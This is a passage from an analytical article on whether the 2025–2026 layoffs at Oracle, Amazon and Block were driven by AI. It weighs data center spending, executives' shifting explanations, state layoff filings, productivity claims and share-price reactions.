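Oracle has customer orders to support this spending. Its backlog of signed contracts grew from $138 billion to $638 billion during the year, and customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware. But Oracle can't collect most of the revenue until it has built the data centers and switched them on. Until then, the money has to come from customers, lenders, shareholders or savings elsewhere in the company, and payroll is one of the few large costs managers can cut within weeks.

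In January, before the layoffs, TD Cowen warned that Oracle was considering cuts of roughly this size as American banks pulled back from financing its data centers, according to an article reposted on longform.social (2026). This forecast is better evidence for a budget shift than explanations given after the layoffs, because the bank's analysts started from Oracle's financing problem and arrived at about the right number of job cuts.

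The need for cash has grown since. For June to August 2026, Oracle reported $23 billion in cash from operations and free cash flow of minus $5 billion, which implies capital expenditure of about $28 billion. That is half of the previous year's total in three months. For the whole of fiscal 2027, Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion, according to Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Oracle Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?*

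### What the cuts save

Oracle doesn't publish its total payroll, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. In fiscal 2026 it spent $24.8 billion on services, sales and marketing, research and development, and administration, where people are the main cost. Those departments had 113,000 employees at the end of the year and more before the layoffs, so the average cost was about $200,000 per employee. Average pay was lower, because that figure also includes contractors, computers and offices. Nearly two thirds of Oracle's staff also work outside the United States, many of them in countries with lower salaries. If each job costs between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, employing 21,000 fewer people saves Oracle $2.1 billion to $4.2 billion a year.

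TD Cowen's projection was much higher, at $8 billion to $10 billion in cash flow. If that were an annual figure, Oracle would have to save at least $267,000 a year per job, even if it had cut 30,000 jobs. The projection makes more sense as a total over several years.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---:|
| Estimated yearly savings from the job cuts | 2.1–4.2 |
| Yearly interest on the notes Oracle issued in fiscal 2026 | 2.4 |
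| Interest on all debt, fiscal 2026 | 4.6 |
| Dividends, fiscal 2026 | 5.8 |
| Free cash flow shortfall, fiscal 2026 | 23.7 |
| Capital expenditure, fiscal 2026 | 55.7 |
| Expected capital expenditure, fiscal 2027 | 90–95 |

Oracle's job cuts save far too little to pay for its data centers. A full year of savings would cover two to four weeks of capital expenditure at the fiscal 2026 rate, and severance uses up five to ten months of the first year's savings.

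Oracle can, however, use the savings to help pay the interest on its debt. The fixed-rate notes it issued during the year cost about $2.4 billion a year in interest, and the job cuts save nearly that much on the low estimate and considerably more on the high one. Lenders care about this because a saving that recurs every year can cover the interest on a loan many times its size. At 6%, $3 billion a year covers the interest on $50 billion, although Oracle would still have to repay the principal.

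Oracle also had alternatives to cutting jobs. The table shows that it paid shareholders $5.8 billion in dividends, more than the job cuts save even on the high estimate. The cost of the data centers explains why Oracle wanted to save money, but not why it chose to cut staff.

### Whether these were AI layoffs

Most of Oracle's 2026 layoffs probably would not have happened without its spending on data centers. In fiscal 2024, before the heaviest spending began, Oracle had $11.8 billion left after capital expenditure and little reason to look for emergency savings. It still laid people off in fiscal 2024 and 2025, when its restructuring costs averaged about $350 million a year. If that is the normal level, a fifth of the 2026 cuts would have happened anyway. Data center spending is the obvious candidate to explain the rest, since it was the biggest change in Oracle's finances.

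This baseline is crude, and "without AI" is as ambiguous here as it was for Cisco. If Oracle alone had stayed out of the AI build-out, it would have kept its cash. If there had been no AI boom at all, it would also have lost much of its growth. Renting out computing infrastructure accounted for $7.9 billion of Oracle's $10 billion increase in revenue in fiscal 2026. Slower growth might have led Oracle to cut jobs.

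The main objection is that nobody has shown that AI took over the work of the people who left. Oracle has published no figures on which tasks AI now does or how many jobs that made unnecessary. The cuts also have older explanations. Analysts cited in TVP World's *Oracle lays off thousands as it shifts to AI cloud infrastructure* (2026) saw them as part of Oracle's move from software that customers run on their own machines to cloud services and AI data centers, rather than as AI alone replacing jobs. Oracle's software license revenue fell 9% in fiscal 2026. The company may also have had too many employees, since its revenue per employee was well below Microsoft's, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!* (2026).

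Oracle's severance costs allow a weak test of whether AI replaced its workers. The company's clearest claim about AI concerned product development, so if AI had replaced many people, that department would probably have taken an unusually large share of the cuts. Oracle groups the costs of product development and administration together, outside its three operating businesses, and that category made up 42% of the restructuring plan's costs. The two departments employ 38% of the remaining staff. Severance per person varies, so the comparison is rough, but Oracle seems to have cut fairly evenly across the company. That looks more like managers meeting a savings target than AI taking over particular tasks.

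Oracle's revenue per employee rose from about $354,000 to $478,000 in a year. Most of the new revenue came from renting out computing power, which depends far more on chips than on staff, so the rise doesn't by itself show that AI made the remaining staff more productive. Employee costs in research and development, which include developers' pay, rose by $234 million in fiscal 2026, although most of the cuts probably came too late in the year to affect that figure much.

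Whether Oracle's layoffs were "because of AI" therefore depends on the meaning:

- **Realized replacement:** Oracle's statement about its product teams is the only direct evidence. It is believable, because writing code is among the things AI does best, but it covers an unknown part of the cuts.
- **Anticipatory cut:** This may describe some of them. When Oracle refers to "adoption and integration" of AI, it doesn't specify whether the AI was already doing the work.
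- **Budget shift:** The finances, the timing and TD Cowen's forecast all support this explanation, even though Oracle never gave it.
- **Lost demand:** This fits badly, since Oracle's cloud revenue grew by 39%.
- **AI washing:** This could apply to the cuts that Oracle would have made in any year, perhaps a fifth of the total. It is a poor explanation for the rest, and a company looking for an excuse would presumably have used it in the email to staff.

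RationalFX called the cuts "entirely AI-driven". Most readers would have taken that to mean that AI now does the work of 25,000 people, and there is no good evidence for that. The label is roughly defensible if it includes shifting money from staff to data centers.

### AI spending at the largest tech companies

Oracle's capital expenditure is extreme at 83% of its revenue, but its larger competitors are spending more in absolute terms. IEEE ComSoc's article gives a projection of $674 billion in combined 2026 capital expenditure for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. An Investor's Business Daily article that a reader posted beneath it cites a later projection, by an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, of $769 billion for those four and Oracle. PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that by July the Financial Times put AI-related spending by the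 same five companies at well over $800 billion. These figures don't all measure quite the same thing, but most of the money goes into data centers and chips.

The Financial Times also counted nearly 50,000 job cuts in 2026 at Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft, about 6% of their corporate workforce. The investment bank Evercore ISI expected Meta to save about $3 billion a year by cutting roughly 8,000 jobs, or $375,000 per job. At that rate, which is probably too high for Oracle, the 50,000 cuts would save about $19 billion a year, or about 2% of the $800 billion.

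Even laying off every corporate employee would not save enough to cover the spending. If 50,000 jobs are 6% of the corporate workforce, the four companies have about 830,000 corporate employees, who would cost about $310 billion a year at the same rate per employee. The spending figure includes Alphabet and the workforce figure doesn't, but adding Alphabet's employees would still leave the savings far below the spending.

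Payroll savings matter more when a company's free cash flow is near zero. Amazon's fell to $1.2 billion over the twelve months to March 2026, from $25.9 billion a year before, according to Investor's Business Daily. At that level, a few billion dollars of savings can keep free cash flow from turning negative. Shifting money from payroll to data centers is therefore a reasonable explanation for layoffs at the few companies building on this scale.

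Paying for data centers can't explain many layoffs beyond the few companies that spend the most on them. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and traced the tech sector's enormous capital expenditure to fewer than half a dozen of them. Across the sample, they found no significant link between how far a company had adopted AI and how much it spent on long-lived assets. Other companies may still cut jobs to pay for AI subscriptions or rented computing power, which don't count as capital expenditure. But those bills are usually far smaller than the cost of a data center, so layoffs at a company like Block need a different explanation.

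## Amazon: one company's changing explanations

Amazon is one of the few companies that spend so much on data centers that they could plausibly have cut jobs to help pay for them, but its executives have mostly blamed its cuts on too many layers of management. It announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Together these came to nearly 9% of its corporate workforce, which Fortune (2025) put at about 350,000 before the first round. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink that workforce, but two days after the October announcement he told investors that AI was not really the reason for the cuts.

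### The statements in order

Jassy and Beth Galetti, the senior vice president in charge of human resources, gave the explanations in messages to employees. Amazon posted the messages the same day on its website, where journalists and investors could read them too.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Reason for having fewer people | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Jassy, to employees | Too many managers and layers | None |
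| June 2025 | Jassy, to employees | Efficiency gains over the next few years | The source of the gains |
| October 28, 2025 | Galetti, to employees | Layers, bureaucracy, moving resources to the "biggest bets" | A reason to be leaner and faster |
| October 30, 2025 | Jassy, to investors | "Culture", meaning layers left by fast growth | Not the reason, "not right now, at least" |
| January 2026 | Jassy, to a news outlet | Pandemic overhiring, which added layers | He denies that it replaces laid-off staff |
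| January 28, 2026 | Galetti, to employees | Layers and bureaucracy | Not mentioned |

The complaint about management layers came before the forecast about AI. In 2024 Jassy wrote of "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings" and asked each senior executive's organization to raise its ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. If the number of individual contributors stayed the same, that would mean about 13% fewer managers. He mentioned generative AI only as one of several businesses Amazon was investing in.

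In June 2025 Jassy told employees that AI would mean fewer people in some jobs and more in others. He said it was hard to know where this would "net out", but he expected a smaller corporate workforce "in the next few years", without giving a number. In the same memo he linked the older campaign to AI, which he called a "substantial catalyst" for making Amazon work like a start-up. He soon repeated on CNBC that fewer people would do the jobs that AI automates, as Fortune (2025) reported.

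In the October memo that Amazon published, Galetti wrote that the 14,000 job cuts would reduce bureaucracy, remove layers and shift resources toward what mattered most to customers. She then asked why a company that was doing well should cut jobs, and her answer was mostly about AI, which she called the most transformative technology since the internet. She argued that Amazon needed fewer layers to keep up because AI lets companies innovate much faster, but she did not write that AI could do the work of the 14,000 employees.

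Asked about headcount on the October 30 earnings call, Jassy said the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He attributed them to culture, saying that a company that grows as fast as Amazon had ends up with more people and more layers.

He was more definite in an interview at the Davos economic forum the following January, a week before the second round. He blamed pandemic overhiring for the bureaucracy and denied that Amazon was replacing laid-off workers with AI, according to OPB's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (2026). Galetti's memo on the 16,000 cuts, also published by Amazon (2026), repeated the points about layers and bureaucracy but did not mention AI.

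### Whether the explanations conflict

Jassy's forecast in June and his denial in October are compatible, because he could expect AI to shrink the workforce over several years without thinking it had done so yet. But he could speak only for his own motives. Managers across Amazon had to choose which jobs to cut, and they had all received his memo about AI four months earlier. Some may well have picked jobs they expected AI to take over soon.

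The two October statements are harder to reconcile. Galetti used AI to explain why Amazon had to be leaner. If she meant it, AI was one cause of the cuts by the counterfactual test, even though it replaced nobody. None of the five meanings of "because of AI" quite covers her argument, in which AI creates competitive pressure and the company reorganizes to move faster.

She also wrote of shifting resources to the biggest bets, while Jassy said the cuts were not really financial. They may have meant different things, since "resources" can mean people, and Jassy may only have meant that poor results hadn't forced the cuts. He was right about that, as Amazon's sales for July to September 2025 rose 13% to $180.2 billion, according to Gizmodo, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that its quarterly profit had risen nearly 40% to about $21 billion.

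Cash, which was also an issue at Oracle, may have mattered more in Amazon's cuts than Jassy suggested. If Amazon saved as much per job as Evercore ISI's estimate implies for Meta, cutting 30,000 jobs would save about $11 billion a year. That figure is probably too high because Amazon's workforce is spread over many countries, but even half of it would be several times the company's free cash flow of $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026. This explanation is an inference from the accounts, and neither Jassy nor Galetti gave it.

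Amazon does not fit the theory of AI washing well, since Jassy told investors that AI was not behind the cuts when crediting AI could have impressed them. His denial deserves some weight because it went against that incentive. But he also had reasons to play down AI's role, since the cuts had set off what Axios called "job apocalypse panic" and he still needed the remaining employees to adopt AI willingly.

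AI's disappearance from the January memo probably doesn't mean that the cause had changed. Bloomberg's *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026) cites people briefed on the plans who said Amazon had let managers choose between cutting in October and waiting until the new year. Galetti's memo fits this account, since she wrote that some teams had not finished October's work until January. The two rounds look like one decision carried out in two steps. RationalFX classed the whole October round as AI-related but can have put at most a small part of January's on its AI list, so it seems to have given different causes to two parts of the same plan.

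Overhiring does not easily explain the timing of the cuts. Amazon had 798,000 employees in 2019 and about 1.5 million in June 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company's 14,000 Job Cuts*. Most of them work outside its offices, many in warehouses, so the total is a poor guide to layers of management. Amazon had also already cut 27,000 jobs in late 2022 and early 2023, and its deadline for thinning out managers had passed in March 2025. If it still had 30,000 too many people after that, either the earlier corrections were too small, or its executives had come to think they could run the company with fewer people than they had thought necessary in 2023. AI could easily have contributed to that change of mind, but so could pressure on cash.

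### "Removing layers" and the jobs Amazon cut

Amazon's campaign against bureaucracy went beyond cutting jobs. Jassy set up a complaint line for inefficiencies, which by October 2025 had drawn some 1,500 responses and led to over 450 changes in how Amazon works, according to Zawya. The campaign was evidently real, but it is less clear whether it explains 30,000 job cuts.

An imaginary department of 100 people might have 84 engineers, 12 team managers and 4 senior managers above them. Meeting Jassy's 15% target would eliminate two managers' jobs, and removing the entire senior layer would eliminate four. A 9% cut, Amazon's overall figure, would eliminate nine, so the company would have to either remove more than half of its managers or lay off engineers as well. Amazon's real ratios may be different, but removing layers could explain cuts on this scale alone only if the company had a great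 many managers.

Layoff notices filed with state governments show that Amazon laid off engineers. In Washington, its home state, the October filing covered 2,303 corporate employees. GeekWire counted more than 600 software development engineers among them, which made engineers the largest group, at over a quarter of the total. Particle.news' *State Filings Show Engineers Took the Biggest Hit in Amazon’s October Layoffs*, an aggregator's summary of filings in four states, puts engineering at nearly 40% of more than 4,700 cuts, with mid-level developers hit hardest. Mid-level developers normally manage nobody, so cutting their jobs doesn't remove a layer of management.

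Other titles are ambiguous. The same filings list more than 500 product and program managers, but many people in such jobs coordinate products and projects and have no staff reporting to them. Removing them might well reduce the meetings Jassy complained about without flattening the hierarchy. GeekWire reported that Amazon also cut many recruiters and human resources staff in Washington. A company that plans to hire fewer people needs fewer recruiters, whatever its reason for hiring less.

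Some of the October cuts came from Amazon giving up on a product, not from removing layers of management. Particle.news describes an internal memo in which an Amazon executive, Steve Boom, announced significant cuts at game studios in Irvine and San Diego and a halt to much of the company's work on big-budget online games. This fits Galetti's phrase about shifting resources much better than it fits Jassy's explanation.

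The January filing supports the official account more strongly. It listed nearly 2,200 Washington employees, mostly in technical roles, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington*. GeekWire found many "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in the software and product teams, and concluded that Amazon was cutting management as well as individual contributors.

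These reports don't compare the people who were cut with the people who stayed. If managers made up 20% of the cuts but only 12% of the staff, for example, Amazon was thinning out its management rather than simply shrinking. Engineers could likewise be the largest group cut only because they were the largest group on staff, so their number doesn't by itself show that AI was behind the cuts. The emphasis on mid-level developers also differs from the finding by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that employment fell among the youngest developers.

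According to the Washington filing, Amazon planned to end the first of these jobs on April 28, and anyone who found another position inside the company before then would not be laid off. So the 16,000 Amazon cuts in RationalFX's total for January to March include about 2,200 jobs in Washington alone that had not ended by March 31.

### Smaller cuts since January

In the January memo, Galetti told employees that regular rounds of broad cuts were "not our plan". Amazon has not announced another round of that size in 2026, but it has kept cutting in smaller steps:

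- **March:** Amazon cuts jobs in its robotics division. Retail Insight Network also reports later cuts in the group that supports independent sellers.
- **May and June:** It lays off 57 people in Washington, among them directors, senior managers and 16 software engineers, according to GeekWire.
- **July:** It cuts an undisclosed number of jobs in its artificial general intelligence unit, which builds large AI models. A spokesperson tells Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, that the company is "sharpening" its focus.
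- **Early October:** It lays off fewer than 1,000 people, mainly in its retail business, as Reuters reports in Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026).
- **Late October:** It cuts about 250 jobs in devices and services. Quasim (2026), in *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit*, gives efficiency and product priorities as the reasons.
- **December 1:** It lays off fewer than 1,000 people in books, Kindle, human resources and Amazon Business, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026).

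In October a spokesperson explained the layoffs by saying that "this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities". KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026) quotes a spokesperson using the same words in December about different departments. This explanation could fit any layoff, so it is no evidence for or against a role for AI. Galetti had promised in both memos that Amazon would keep hiring in strategic areas, but she gave no numbers, so the promise is difficult to check.

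The most direct evidence about AI comes from two senior employees who spoke anonymously to reporters for OPB's article. They said that when a team loses people, some of those who remain get the impression that managers expect them to cover the lost colleagues' work with AI. Jassy's denial could still be true, since on this account the cuts come first and AI is supposed to fill the gap afterward. Some of the cuts would then be anticipatory in practice, whatever the executives intended. But this account comes from only two people in a company with hundreds of thousands of office workers, and they described what managers expected of AI without saying how much work it had taken over.

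At Amazon, AI is most likely to have already replaced workers in customer service. Jassy wrote in June 2025 that the company had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI and that it worked better than before. *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) reported that customer service was among the teams that lost jobs in October 2026, along with seller support and retail engineering. This sequence is consistent with the chatbot having taken over some of the work, but the spokesperson's statement about structure didn't mention the chatbot. To settle the matter, Amazon would have to show how many questions the chatbot now resolves that employees used to answer.

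## Block: cutting staff for what AI is expected to do

On February 26, 2026, Jack Dorsey, who runs Block, announced that the company would go from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Block owns Square, which handles payments for shops and restaurants, and Cash App, which consumers use to send, spend and borrow money. Dorsey told investors that AI was the reason for the layoffs, whereas Amazon's chief executive had told investors four months earlier that AI was not behind his company's. The cut was closer to 40% than to the "nearly half" that Dorsey described and headlines repeated.

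In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Dorsey wrote that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company". He argued that a much smaller team using these tools could already do more and do it better, and that most companies would come to the same conclusion within a year. *Jack Dorsey’s Block cuts nearly half of its staff in AI gamble* quotes a note to employees in which he denied that Block was in trouble.

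The accounts support that denial. Block's gross profit, which is revenue minus direct costs such as the bitcoin it buys for resale, rose 17% in 2025 to $10.36 billion. Its chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, said in the *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* that the company had spent $2.3 billion that year buying back its own shares. If an employee costs $250,000 a year, that money would have paid the 4,000 employees it cut for more than two years. Unlike Oracle, Block wasn't short of cash when it cut staff, so a budget shift explains little here.

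A profitable company may still want higher profits. On the day of the layoffs, Block forecast that in 2026 its gross profit would grow 18% and its adjusted operating income, which excludes restructuring costs and some other items, would grow 54%. Operating income can grow that much faster than gross profit only if operating costs grow much more slowly, and Ahuja said the forecast reflected "a smaller cost structure".

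### How Dorsey settled on 4,000

Dorsey described the calculation on a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Fortune (2026) reported in April. He and his colleagues first asked how few people could keep the service running all the time, then how many Block would need to comply with its regulators, and finally how many it would need to grow as promised and "rebuild the company as an intelligence". They considered what a company built today with the latest AI tools would look like and arrived at a cut of 40%.

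This method counts all spare staff, including those whose jobs AI hasn't affected. Almost any company employs more people than it needs to keep its service running and satisfy regulators, so the first two questions would have produced a number well below 10,000 even in 2019. AI is mainly relevant to the third question, which concerns a company that Block still had to build.

Dorsey was also open about acting early. He told employees that he preferred one hard cut to "a slow reduction of people toward the same outcome", and NewsX quotes his warning that repeated layoffs destroy morale and trust. He evidently thought Block would eventually need far fewer people and saw no point in waiting. That is almost by definition an anticipatory cut, although he also claimed that the tools were already delivering results.

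Dorsey's third reason sounds a lot like Jassy's. In the note to employees, he credited AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams", and Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reports that he blamed a chain of command that slowed down information. A company can remove managers for that reason whether or not AI can do their work.

### What Block's tools could do in February

Ahuja told Estrada (2026) that new tools had convinced Block's leaders that smaller teams could take on "really meaningful bodies of work". The best known of these tools is Goose, a program that lets models from any AI company carry out tasks such as editing and running code. Block began building it in early 2024.

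As one measure of the benefit, Block reported at the time that its engineers were each shipping over 40% more code than in September. If 100 engineers become 40% more productive, 71 of them can do what all 100 did before, so a company that didn't want more software could let 29% go.

Block cut about 40% of its staff. Even if every recruiter, lawyer and support worker had gained as much from AI as the engineers, the gains would explain only 29 of the 40 percentage points. The true share is probably lower, because Block gave no such figure for other jobs. If half of its employees were engineers, for example, the measured gain would account for about 1,400 of the 4,000 jobs. The amount of code is also a poor measure of an engineer's work, much of which is deciding what to build and finding out why something broke.

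Ahuja was more careful than Dorsey. She told investors that some of the automation was nearly complete and some was at an earlier stage, and that its long-term effect "will depend on thoughtful implementation at scale". Dorsey's claim that AI was already doing the work was therefore true of part of the engineering. The rest of the cut was a bet that AI would improve, plus the removal of whatever slack he found. Fortune (2026) reported that Block also laid off people who worked on AI, one of whom had joined weeks before. A company replacing particular tasks with AI would more likely have kept them, so this looks more like managers working toward an overall headcount target.

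### Andreessen's argument from timing

In March, Marc Andreessen argued that until December 2025 AI had not been good enough to do any of the jobs companies were cutting. If he was right, a company that planned its layoffs in the autumn could not have been replacing people with AI. Even Block, which announced its cuts at the end of February, would have had only about two months to replace anyone with it.

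Measurements of AI models don't show such a sudden change in December. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks, most of them in software. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. Steady exponential growth between those points would put it at four or five hours in December 2025, though this estimate is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

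A model that can do half of all four-hour programming tasks cannot do a programmer's job, because somebody still has to pick the tasks, notice which ones failed and fix them. So Andreessen was roughly right about whole jobs. But a company doesn't need AI to do a whole job to cut one. In the example of the 100 engineers, the 71 who stay each do a complete job with AI's help, and the other 29 jobs disappear even though AI can't do any of them alone. Block was also measuring its gains from September, well before Andreessen's cutoff.

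His argument is strong against the claim that AI had fully taken over the work of 4,000 people by February, but it doesn't apply to a cut made in anticipation of better AI. A manager who saw how fast the models were improving could reasonably plan for what the models would do in the summer.

That expectation proved right for coding. In April, an internal tool called Builderbot was making 15% of the changes to Block's live software almost by itself, with a person deciding only whether to release them, according to the company's *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). By June, AI agents helped write and review nearly all such changes, Dorsey wrote in Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). "Helped" could mean very little, but other companies report a similar shift. The AI developer Anthropic said in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September,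 according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), though Anthropic sells Claude and AI companies adopt such tools earlier than most.

Even if Block was right about the AI models, that doesn't show it could manage with 40% fewer people, since many of those who left presumably did not write code. It also doesn't support the claim that the February cuts reflected what AI had already done.

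### Whether Block had simply hired too many people

Block had about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019, when it was still called Square, and nearly 13,000 at the end of 2023. It grew partly by buying Afterpay, a service that lets shoppers pay in installments, in early 2022. The cut to just under 6,000 returned Block to roughly its size at the end of 2020.

After the announcement, Dorsey admitted on X that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic. He said this happened because he had built separate companies for Square and Cash App instead of one, a mistake he said he had corrected by mid-2024. At its investor day in November 2025, Block (2025) credited much of its improvement since 2022 to organizing employees by function, and its executives expected to find more savings.

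Block was already cutting jobs when it blamed AI. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) described a restructuring that began in 2024 as Block's shares lagged, with rolling job cuts often linked to performance reviews. Less than three weeks before Block announced 4,000 cuts, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that up to 10% of the workforce could lose their jobs in the latest reviews. If those people were among the 4,000, up to 1,000 of the cuts, or a quarter, would have happened without any new decision about AI.

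Overhiring does not easily explain the rest. Square's gross profit in 2019 was about $1.9 billion, or roughly $500,000 per employee. By 2025 Block's gross profit was about $1 million per employee, a large increase even after inflation, which doesn't suggest a company with twice the staff it needs. It's also hard to see why Dorsey would have kept 4,000 unneeded people when he merged the two structures in 2024. The same objection applied to Amazon, but it is stronger here because Dorsey said he had already fixed the problem.

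Overhiring and AI probably both contributed to the layoffs. Earlier overhiring may have left teams with some slack, making it easier to cut 40% of the staff without the service failing. The rapid progress of AI at the end of 2025 better explains why Dorsey acted in February and why he cut so much at once. If Block had only wanted to remove the remaining slack, it would have had little reason to go beyond another round of about 10%.

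### What has happened since

Block's engineers have become much more productive by its own measures. By mid-April, each was making over 2.5 times as many changes to live software as in January. Part of that increase comes from the layoffs, because fewer people were sharing the work. If Block laid off engineers at the same rate as other staff, the remaining 60% would each have had to make 1.67 times as many changes to keep the total constant. At 2.5 times, the total would have risen by half despite the smaller staff, which is more than the layoffs alone can explain.

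Dorsey also reported that the share of software changes followed by an incident was over 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier, and that it kept falling after the layoffs. This could mean that AI was doing the work well, or that engineers using AI were splitting their work into smaller changes. Smaller changes are each less likely to break something, and they raise the number of changes per engineer, so both figures could improve without the software getting any better.

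Block's gross profit rose 22% to $3.24 billion in July to September, and its adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on Block's shareholder letter. The report also gives the losses on loans and transactions, so readers can estimate how much of the extra profit came from lower costs.

| July to September, millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
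|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gross profit | 2,662 | 3,240 | +578 |
| Losses on loans and transactions | 363 | 602 | +239 |
| All other adjusted costs | 1,819 | 1,715 | −104 |
| Adjusted operating income | 480 | 923 | +443 |

Lower costs account for only about a quarter of the increase in profit. The rest came from gross profit growing by more than losses did. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credited the result almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, while *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) also pointed to steady consumer spending. Neither has much to do with AI replacing staff. Loan volume was already up 69% in the last quarter of 2025, before the layoffs.

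Costs fell by only 6% even though the company had 40% fewer employees. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, cutting 4,000 would save $250 million a quarter, so Block must have been spending about $150 million more on other things. Ahuja had announced more spending on sales, marketing and AI infrastructure. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) reported that product development costs fell by 11% while gross profit rose, and concluded that AI was making up for the lost staff. That is possible, but a payments company can keep earning for a while from products its former employees built, so a lack of new products would take longer to show up in the accounts.

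The adjusted figures also exclude the cost of the layoffs. Block has spent about $495 million on restructuring this year, or roughly $124,000 per person laid off. Two quarters of saved payroll would cover that total. Restructuring costs and legal provisions pushed Block to an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter. In the second quarter, adjusted profit reached a record, but operating income under standard accounting rules was $447 million, down from $484 million a year earlier.

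In August an analyst asked Dorsey about Block's progress. "I would say we're definitely on track," he answered, according to StatementDog's *Block, Inc. (XYZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the call. His main evidence was how quickly Block released products, especially Buzz, a program where people and AI agents work together. A very small team had built Buzz, which supports his view of what small teams can do on new software. This is weaker evidence about customer support or compliance, where Block has published no comparable numbers.

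Hodjat's forecast of productivity gains within six months to a year was too cautious for software development at Block, where the gains seem to have already arrived when he made it. The forecast has not yet come true for companies in general, but the period it covers has not ended. Owen Jennings, who leads Block's business side, did not expect direct revenue from selling AI tools to others until the last quarter of 2026.

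There is little sign so far that Block has had to undo its cuts as Klarna did. Ahuja told Estrada in March that Block had set no hard cap on headcount and would keep hiring in sales and AI engineering, and the company enlarged its field sales team in the first quarter. This hiring is meant to support growth rather than refill jobs that AI failed to do. The annual report due in early 2027 should show how many people Block employs now.

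### Why companies might prefer to name AI

A chief executive who attributes layoffs to AI promises investors more profit from fewer people, whereas blaming weak demand would warn them that sales may fall. University of Sydney (2026) points to a strong financial incentive to be seen embracing AI, since AI-related stocks have produced about 75% of the returns of the S&P 500 index of large American companies since ChatGPT launched. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the consultancy Oxford Economics suspected in January that companies were using AI as cover for routine cuts. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Financial Times that many of the cuts were an attempt to "impress" investors.

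A company that has spent heavily on AI has a further reason to cut staff. A research team writing in Fortune (2026) examined hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by listed American companies over five years, and found that announcements of AI-related job cuts rose along with announcements of AI investment. The researchers think managers who have made such investments are under pressure to show a quick return, and cutting staff produces one. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because companies talked more about AI in every context over those five years, and because the same correlation would appear if the investments were really replacing workers.

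Block's shares rose over 20%, from $54.53 before the announcement to nearly $69 in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2026). Investors learned of the layoffs, the good results and the higher profit forecast on the same evening, so nobody can tell how much of the gain was due to the mention of AI. Many of them would presumably have welcomed a cut of 4,000 jobs even without an explanation. The shares closed at $87.63 on November 4 after rising 15.3% that day on the third-quarter results, according to SmartArena's *Block* (2026). That was 61% above their price before the layoffs.

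Most companies that cited AI did not do so well. CNBC followed 23 S&P 500 companies that had linked layoffs to AI, and by May 15, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading Lower* (2026). The 13 had lost about 25% on average. But 13 out of 23 is close to the half expected by chance, and the count doesn't adjust for how the overall market had moved.

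The Financial Times did allow for that in a July analysis of announcements from the previous year, reprinted by The Irish Times (2026) in August. Share prices were higher the next day after fewer than half of the announcements. Over the next 30 trading days, about six weeks, companies that cited AI trailed the technology-heavy Nasdaq index by almost 10%. The gap was roughly 4% for companies that gave other reasons, according to SocialTalent's *Tech’s Layoff Wave Is a Hiring Problem Wearing an AI Costume*. The reprint doesn't state how many companies were in the sample, and in a small sample a few large falls could produce the whole difference.

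Investors may have doubted the AI explanation, as SocialTalent concluded, but the companies that cited AI also differed from the others. Many sold software, and investors had been selling off software shares all year for fear that AI would make the products obsolete. Such a company is likely to mention AI when it cuts jobs, and its shares are likely to keep falling whatever reason it gives. A fairer test would compare software companies that cited AI with those that cut jobs at the same time but gave another reason.

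The analysis makes it hard to argue that citing AI reliably raises a share price. Companies may still have cited AI for that purpose, because their motives depended on what executives expected when they wrote their announcements. In early March 2026, executives had no six-week averages, but they had just seen Block's shares jump by more than a fifth overnight.

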